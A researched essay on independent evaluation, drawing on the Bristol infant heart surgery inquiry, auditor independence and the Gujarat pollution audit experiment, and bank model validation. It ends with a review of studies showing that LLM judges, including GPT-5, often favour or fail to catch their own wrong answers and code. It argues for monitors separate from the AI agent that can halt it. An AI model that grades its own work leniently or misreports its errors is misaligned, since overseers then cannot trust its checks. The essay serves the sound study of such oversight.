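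A public inquiry later examined the Bristol heart service. The table shows deaths after open-heart surgery on babies under a year old, taken from the BRI Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events Relevant to and Including Expression of Concerns*. It also shows the national rates the inquiry used for comparison, which sometimes cover slightly different years.

| Bristol figures for | Operations | Deaths | Bristol rate | National rate |
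|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| 1989/90 annual report | 40 | 15 | 38% | 19% |
| 1990 | 39 | 5 | 13% | 16% |
| 1991 | 46 | 14 | 30% | 16% |

A single year's figures were easy to explain away. At the national rate, six or seven of the 29 babies in 1988 would have died, so the excess was only four or five deaths. James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon, attributed the poor results to a small number of complex cases. The surgeons were then reassured by the figures for 1990, which turned out to be an exception.

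But the surgeons had plenty of information. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* records that the unit combined several years of data because the annual numbers were so small. By 1989 the combined figures consistently showed results worse than the national average. As early as 1986, a professor in Wales had described the unit as at the bottom of the UK league for quality. Other people could therefore have detected the problem too. Bolsin's advantages were that he had seen the same surgery done better elsewhere and had no results of his own to defend.

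### Seven years of telling people

In 1989 Bolsin first approached the professor of anesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become the hospital trust's chief executive. Most of the letter was about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. In the fourth paragraph, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Concerns 1990*, Bolsin wrote that the death rate for babies was "one of the highest in the country" and needed attention. Roylance took it as a letter about trust status and didn't ask for the evidence. Bolsin told the inquiry that Wisheart then summoned him and warned that his future in Bristol would not be secure if he took such information to outsiders. Wisheart denied that the meeting happened.

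In 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began tabulating the results for 233 children who had had open-heart surgery in the previous two years. They found worryingly high death rates for three heart defects. Over the next two years Bolsin took the data to professors of surgery and anesthesia, the new head of cardiac services and the Department of Health. Peter Doyle, an official at the department, received the figures in an envelope during a taxi ride in July 1994 and filed them unread. He still wrote to the hospital about the death rates, and accepted its reassurance that a new surgeon was on the way. Official assessors later thought his response appropriate overall, according to Hansard (2002), but the inquiry considered his failure to read the data serious.

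Bolsin's colleagues shared many of his concerns but found them hard to raise with Wisheart. In April 1994 the head of anesthesia arranged a private dinner so that Bolsin and Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, could talk to Wisheart about the results. When the head of anesthesia asked whether anyone had concerns, neither Bolsin nor Angelini replied, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

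The final crisis concerned Joshua Loveday, an 18-month-old boy. Janardan Dhasmana was due to operate on him to switch two major arteries. On 11 January 1995, the evening before the operation, nine doctors met to decide whether it should go ahead. They agreed that there was no clinical reason to stop, since Dhasmana's results in children of that age were within the acceptable range. Bolsin objected on institutional rather than clinical grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an outside review of the whole service but did not mention it. The inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have made other arrangements if they had known. The operation went ahead on 12 January, and Joshua died that day.

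Outside experts visited Bristol in February 1995, more than six years after Bolsin first became concerned and four and a half years after his letter. The hospital then limited complex heart surgery on children until a new surgeon arrived that May. It changed Bolsin's rota in April, and he left for a job in Australia in February 1996. The doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council, disciplined three doctors, including Roylance, according to The Independent's *Bristol heart inquiry*.

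### What the inquiry found

The BRI Inquiry sat from 1998 to 2001 and heard evidence from 577 witnesses. Its *Final Report Summary* estimates that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery in Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit. The death rate was probably about double the rate for England as a whole. Bolsin had been told for years that Bristol had more difficult cases, but the inquiry rejected that explanation.

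The inquiry described the surgeons as dedicated and hard-working. Its review of case notes found problems mainly in how the hospital organised care, especially intensive care, rather than in surgical technique. This helps explain how the surgeons could miss the problem. A surgeon who reviews an operation and finds no technical mistake may conclude that nothing went wrong, even though children are dying at twice the usual rate.

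Part of the problem at Bristol was that complaints led back to the person whose work was in question. Britain had an official procedure for raising concerns about a doctor, in which three senior colleagues investigated. Wisheart at one time held two of the three posts from which those colleagues were drawn. Roylance relied on Wisheart for advice about the service, and Wisheart drafted replies to outsiders who asked about it. When Roylance finally agreed to an independent review, he asked Wisheart to set it up. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* concluded that Wisheart should have recognised his own lack of objectivity and arranged some check on the unit.

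The inquiry found that nobody inside or outside the hospital was monitoring the quality of the service. The national group that funded it thought that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were doing so, and the College thought that the funders or the hospital were.

Lack of power doesn't explain the whole delay. Bolsin buried the most important point of his letter, and in early 1994 he told an official at the Department of Health that there seemed little need for further investigation. He never took his data to Dhasmana, who might have listened, and he and Black misclassified four deaths. The inquiry still considered the data broadly accurate and thought he was right to persist. He had good reason for some of his caution, because his evidence depended on the cooperation of the people he was evaluating. When colleagues urged him to share the figures with the surgeons, he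 replied that he might lose access to the records.

Dhasmana's self-criticism helped him to abandon one operation, but it did not give him a reliable view of the whole service. He chose to stop performing the artery switch on newborns in 1992 after five babies had died, went to Birmingham for training, and gave up the procedure in 1993 when he still wasn't satisfied. But he carried on with older children, and neither he nor most of his colleagues recognised how much the dispute was affecting the team before Joshua's operation.

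### How far the analogy goes

The Bristol case is better evidence for independent evaluation than the ordinary work of anesthesiologists. An experienced surgeon misread the results of his own operations for years, even though he had the figures. But it is a single case, and it became famous because it went badly wrong. If an anesthetist elsewhere had privately persuaded a surgeon to change course, there would have been no public inquiry and we would probably never have heard about it.

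The ordinary separation of the two jobs supports a narrower claim, that when a task is demanding and a failure needs an immediate response, someone other than the person doing the task should watch for the failure. The closest parallel in AI is a separate monitor that follows an agent's actions as they happen and can halt the agent. The dispute over oral surgery suggests asking what such a monitor can do. One that can only send a warning to the agent, or to an operator who is busy with something else, resembles the dental assistant who can tell the surgeon that the child has stopped breathing but cannot help.

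Excellent surgeons still work with anesthesiologists, but this does not show that excellent AI models will still need evaluators to grade their answers. Even a perfect surgeon would need an anesthesiologist to keep the patient asleep and breathing, so there is no reason for the anesthesiologist's value to fall as surgeons improve. The value of grading does depend on mistakes, because a model that made none would give the evaluator nothing to catch. Medical checks that aim to catch mistakes, such as surgical checklists and second readings of mammograms, are closer parallels.

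It is also a poor guide to how companies should be evaluated. Surgeons and anesthesiologists usually work in the same hospital, often for the same employer, and both want the operation to succeed. This arrangement is enough for monitoring a patient's oxygen level, but it was not enough in Bristol, where Bolsin's findings threatened the reputation of a senior surgeon who was also the trust's medical director. Bolsin had a separate role but was not independent of the organisation, because the people he needed to convince could ignore his findings and change his working conditions.

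Bolsin could also count deaths, which leave no room for lenient grading, and a national register made it possible to compare Bristol with other hospitals. Even so, it took several years of data to show that the excess deaths were not due to chance. Someone evaluating a new AI model may have no agreed measure of harm and no comparable models, and the developer may release the next version before the evidence on the first is available.

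## What has auditing learned about who should choose and pay the checker?

Stephen Bolsin depended on the hospital whose surgeons he was criticising. A company's auditor works for a separate firm, but the company usually chooses that firm and pays its fees, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

In a financial audit, outside accountants examine the evidence behind a company's accounts. They might compare recorded sales with contracts and bank statements, count warehouse stock, or ask managers to justify an estimate. They then give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. The opinion isn't a guarantee, because auditors check samples and use judgment where the rules are unclear.

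Companies have good reason to pay for their own audits, since investors and lenders are wary of unaudited accounts and no single shareholder wants to pay for an audit that benefits all of them. Government inspectors could do the work without the conflict of interest, but there are rarely enough of them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that public inspections tend to follow complaints or signs of risk instead of covering everyone.

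Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Reputation offers some protection, since approval from a firm that approves everything is worth little. But that only helps if investors can tell strict firms from lenient ones, and the client may prefer to hire a lenient one.

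### Enron and the reforms

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents while Enron was under investigation, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

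In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) saw the scandals of this period as a failure of American auditing "to deliver true independence". They proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals gradually, often without their noticing.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose Title II bars auditors from selling nine kinds of non-audit services to the companies they audit. According to *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, these include designing financial information systems, valuing assets, running the internal audit and giving legal advice. In January 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted detailed rules that bar accountants from auditing bookkeeping done by their own firm, which would be self-assessment even if the bookkeeper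 and the auditor had never met.

The Act also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change audit firms from time to time, but Congress did not require it. Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them.

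These reforms addressed self-review and auditors' income from consulting, but the company still selects and pays its auditor. Independent directors have less to hide than managers do, though they may also want to avoid a public correction of the accounts.

### Bias without corruption

Fines and the threat of prison should discourage corrupt auditors, who know the right answer and report a different one. They should do less to change the mind of an auditor who sincerely believes the client's version.

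*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether taking someone's side changes what people privately believe. One involved 139 auditors whom one of the four largest accounting firms had recently hired from Andersen. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they were working for a possible investor.

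The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client or money at stake, and the consent form's title, "Auditor independence and bias", had more or less told them what the study was about. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

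Age and years of experience made no difference to the auditors' answers. This doesn't quite test whether experience protects against bias, which would require comparing the gap between the two roles among junior auditors with the gap among senior ones. Most of the participants were also fairly junior, with an average age of 29.

These auditors might have knowingly favoured their imaginary client, so the other two experiments, each with 112 members of the public, were designed to rule that out. Participants worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers commented on their clients' valuations, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. An adviser earned an extra $3 if this private figure was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight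 accounting and finance professors.

An adviser who knew the company's real value had every reason to state it. But in one experiment, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. In the other experiment, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

The advisers knew their role had affected them but underestimated by how much. In the last experiment, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their figures by about $1.1 million, but their figures were $2.4 million above the professors'. Advisers could also bet that their figures were within $1.5 million of the right answer. In that experiment, 57% took the bet, though only 25% were that close.

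So people who are trying to be accurate, and have been promised money for it, can still be biased towards their own side. The experiments are less informative about what increases this bias. Advisers on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than those who shared in the outcome or hoped for more business from the client. Bias also did not differ significantly between advisers who had chatted with their clients and those who had never met them. But there were only about nine advisers in each combination of role and condition, so Moore and colleagues could have missed quite large effects. The rewards were also small, and none of these participants had a professional duty to be impartial.

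If the bias works this way in real audits, asking auditors to be more careful won't remove it, and rewarding accuracy may not remove all of it. It would be safer to change who the auditor works for, so that the auditor has no side to take. These experiments could only simulate that change.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan made that change in a real audit market in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

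The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the compulsory rotation that Congress had decided against. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone trusted the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

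The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
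- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, which gave the researchers an independent measurement to compare with both kinds of audit.

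Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
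| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the back-checks did. Under the reformed system, that gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reporting fell by about 80%.

The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the reformed system. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Within the same firm, the share of readings reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants that had hired the firm directly. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the back-checks and again found more accurate reporting under the reformed system, but the sample was smaller and the difference was not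 statistically significant.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

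Accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures tentative because they depend on uncertain estimates of pollution damage.

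### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show whether the effect came mainly from random assignment, the back-checks or the higher pay, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes together. Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants.

The pollution readings that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone in the reformed system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that the back-checks helped too. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors whose work had recently been checked reported more accurately at other plants that had hired them.

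The parts probably also depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could take the money and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some back-checking. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost would have little reason to take them.

Evidence from credit ratings isolates the effect of payment a little better, though it is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

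The Gujarat study is better evidence about corruption than about unconscious bias. An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is invented, and such readings leave much less room for honest disagreement than the value of a company. The accuracy bonus might therefore help less when auditors have to judge whether an estimate is reasonable. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. They don't know how well the reform would last, since the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

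Even so, the experiment shows that an outside checker can fail badly when the party being checked chooses and pays it, despite formal qualifications, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence. The same firms did much better when someone else appointed and paid them and repeated some of their measurements. For AI evaluators, whose payment and access often depend on the developer, the experiment supports making all three changes together, but it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough.

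### Who checks the auditors?

American financial auditing has a form of back-check, but companies still choose their auditors. PCAOB inspectors review some audits by every firm with more than 100 listed clients each year, and they inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. Part I.A of each public inspection report lists the most serious findings, where the inspectors believe the auditor approved a company's accounts, or its internal controls over them, without enough evidence.

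The table shows how often inspectors made such findings about Big Four audits. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the rest from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with Part I.A findings |
|---|---|
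| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse. The rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that in 2025 the rate was still 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the two next-largest firms. Auditors of brokerage firms had the worst results, with faults in 66% of inspected audits (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

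A finding means that investors had less reason to trust the auditor's approval than they thought, but not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also warns that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so the rates may not represent a firm's work as a whole.

The drop to 8% in 2025 is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the probability of such a large fall by chance at about 1 in 6,000. The calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, which they are not, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation. The audits may have improved, the inspectors may have chosen easier ones, or the regulator may have become more lenient.

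Some of the improvement is probably real. Results were already getting better in 2024, before the PCAOB's leadership changed, and the board attributed this to its own "focused efforts". But if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, had replaced all but one of its members, cut its funding and required it to shed staff. The House had also voted to abolish the PCAOB, although the Senate removed that proposal from the bill. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

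Audit firms see their inspection reports in draft and can ask the board to change them. The reports on the four largest firms were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but says this is speculation about a confidential process. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that the board didn't relax its standards for every firm, but they don't rule out special treatment for the four largest, which have the most political influence.

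Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for its income. But the SEC controls its budget and appointments, and central payment doesn't protect an inspector from that kind of control.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks face a similar problem with the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold. They can lose a lot of money if a model is faulty. In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get the model changed.

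According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on three things. Challengers need *incentives* to find faults, so they should generally be people who didn't build the model, don't use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. They also need the *competence* to understand the model and the *influence* to get the problems they find fixed. Bolsin had the incentives and the competence but not the influence.

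*9 Judges, 2 Votes* treats incentives, competence and influence as matters of the evaluator's institutional position. That is true of incentives and influence, but competence depends on what the evaluator knows, which a move to another department won't change. The regulators also took a more flexible view of separation than the essay does. They wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

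In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But it no longer includes the general advice that validators should have no stake in the result. Instead, the regulators say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. Supervisors won't criticise banks simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

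The new wording has some merit, since a separate department can still do a useless review. But outsiders can check who a reviewer reports to more easily than they can check rigour, and experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people with a side to take can believe they are being rigorous when they aren't.

Even under the old guidance, validators could be the bank's own employees. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) places them in the second of the three lines of defence. The bank still chooses and pays them. This arrangement can work well for finding errors that would cost the bank money, because the bank wants to know about them. It works less well for errors that benefit the bank, such as a model that understates the bank's risks and so lets it hold less capital.

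The revised guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses them has to decide for itself who should check them and how independent the checker should be.

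## Do AI models judge their own work fairly, and do better models do it better?

A bank that uses a language model could ask the same model to check its own output. This is cheap and fast, and developers already do it. They use LLM judges to compare models, give feedback during training and decide whether an agent's work is good enough to use. The judge is often the model that produced the work, or a closely related one.

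More capable models are generally more accurate judges, but it is less clear whether they judge their own work more fairly. Some studies find that stronger models are more likely to stand by their own mistakes. Others find that most of this effect disappears with a better comparison, or that many models mark their own answers down. Most of these studies tested models that are now well behind the best.

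### Telling bias from merit

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. To measure it, researchers need a separate way to judge quality. If a strong model picks its own answer over a weaker model's nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or its answers may actually be better that often. Many early studies used tasks such as summarising news articles, which have no answer key to show which answer is better.

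In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (April 2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered the questions, then compared their answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The judges did not see which model had written which answer. They judged each pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position.

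The informative pairs have one right answer and one wrong one. A judge that picks its own answer shows legitimate self-preference if that answer is right and harmful self-preference if it is wrong. The rate of harmful self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answer in pairs where that answer is the wrong one. This rate is close to the miss rate of a self-check, except that the judge also sees the correct answer, which should make the mistake easier to spot.

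The table shows two invented models, each judging 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is right.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is right | 40 | 90 |
| Own answer is right, and the model picks it | 30 | 88 |
| Own answer is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Own answer is wrong, and the model picks it anyway | 24 | 8 |
| Share of picks for itself that are right | 30 of 54 (56%) | 88 of 96 (92%) |
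| Rate of harmful self-preference | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Correct verdicts | 66 | 90 |

The stronger model nearly always picks its own answer, and it is nearly always right to. It is the better judge overall, wrongly favouring itself only 8 times, compared with 24 for the weaker model. But when it has made a mistake, it is twice as likely as the weaker model to miss it. The stronger model is therefore the better choice for deciding between two answers, but people shouldn't rely on it to find its own remaining mistakes.

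Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. Models that did better on the tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, preferred its own answer on MATH500, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Weaker models made this mistake less often, though the link between skill and the mistake was weaker on the programming tasks.

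### Style and belief

A judge that doesn't know who wrote an answer might still recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026, first released in December 2025), Mahbub and Feng tested this with five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with the others'.

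DeepSeek-V3 judged itself better than the other models 73% of the time, but its win rate was only 66% according to the answer key. The weaker models underrated themselves. The three larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was the wrong one. The judges also tended to prefer their own wrong answers when they could recognize them (a correlation of 0.63).

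Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. But the bias came back when each judge rewrote its competitor's answer in its own words, so that both answers sounded alike. If style were the whole explanation, the bias should have shrunk further. The judges apparently picked the answer they agreed with.

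The belief that led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right when it judges its own work. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can remove self-preference completely, because a judge would have to set aside its own view of what is correct. Hiding the author's name or disguising the style therefore deals with only part of the problem.

### Is it bias, or just a hard question?

A model that has got a question wrong will probably struggle to judge anyone's answer to it. It may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is right, rather than because it favours itself. In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge is biased towards itself, it should back its own wrong answer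 more often than the other model's.

They reran Chen and colleagues' experiment using the probability that a judge would vote for each answer. The table shows five of the eleven models. The figures for other models' answers are calculated from the differences that Roytburg and colleagues report.

| Average probability of backing a wrong answer | MATH500, own | MATH500, another model's | MMLU, own | MMLU, another model's |
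|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 36% | 19% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48% | 50% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 25% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 34% | 62% | 43% |

On MATH500, the control removed about 99% of the apparent bias on average, and seven of the eleven models were no more likely to back their own wrong answer than another model's. The average is a little misleading because models that fell below zero offset those that stayed above it. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its bias, but this result is uncertain because it got only 20 of the relevant problems wrong. On MMLU, seven of the eleven models still showed a statistically significant bias.

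Roytburg and colleagues applied the same control to three other studies, including Mahbub and Feng's. On the reading questions, the bias disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B but not for Llama 4 Scout. Across all the datasets, difficulty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference.

The control made the effect much smaller, but the remaining bias still grew with capability. On MMLU, larger models in all three families showed more of it than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from about 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 19 in the largest.

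The control shows whether a model favours itself, but a self-check can fail without any favouritism. Llama 3.3 70B showed no bias towards itself on MATH500, yet it still gave its own wrong answers an average 21% probability of being correct. These misses come from a lack of ability, which supports the view that checks should matter less as models improve. But it also means that another judge that finds the same questions hard probably wouldn't help much.

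### Judges that mark themselves down

Answer keys don't help with open-ended questions, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality. In April 2026 they gave 20 models 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

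Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, and a choice counted only if the model made it with the answers in both orders. Yang and colleagues compared how often a model chose its own answer with how often it chose one particular answer when neither was its own, to account for general habits such as preferring long answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral (Grok 4 Fast, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 3B). LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also favoured its own answers strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

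The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship to its bias, which is evidence against both a simple rule that better models are more biased and the hope that they become fair. But the bias scores mean little for Llama 3.2 3B, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1. When one answer was clearly better, these models picked it only 51% to 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

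The definition of equal quality is also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Human experts agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs, though the pairs were chosen to be difficult. A model that marked down its own answer might have been biased against it, or it might have detected a real fault that the scoring models missed.

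Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) looks for self-preference in writing rather than in right and wrong answers. It reanalyses an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by each of the five models.

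A judge might often choose its own descriptions because every judge tends to choose them, or because it tends to choose anything a model wrote. Żatuchin subtracted both effects and found an extra preference of 1.9 percentage points for the judge's own writing (95% range −0.8 to 4.6), which is compatible with no preference. The experiment was large enough to find a preference of about four points but not a much smaller one, and the models are several generations old.

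The judges did share a strong preference for text written by models. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. If a company replaced a model's self-check with a check by a different model, the new judge would still have this preference. It would be separate from the writer, but its errors would not be independent of the writer's when it compared machine writing with human writing.

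### Detailed rubrics and newer models

Judges might have less room for bias if they had to answer narrow yes-or-no questions instead of choosing the better answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026) with twelve judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 families. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges had to say whether a piece of code would pass particular tests, and the researchers knew the correct answers from running the code.

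GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with about 97% of its verdicts correct. But it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was about 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several weaker judges had ratios close to 1, where 1 means no self-preference.

Even with a ratio of 20, GPT-5 may catch most of its own mistakes. For example, if it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own, it would still catch 80% of its own. GPT-5's failures are probably also harder to spot than a weak model's. Pombal and colleagues write that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 compares different failures by different models. Even so, GPT-5 is an excellent judge overall but much less reliable on its own errors.

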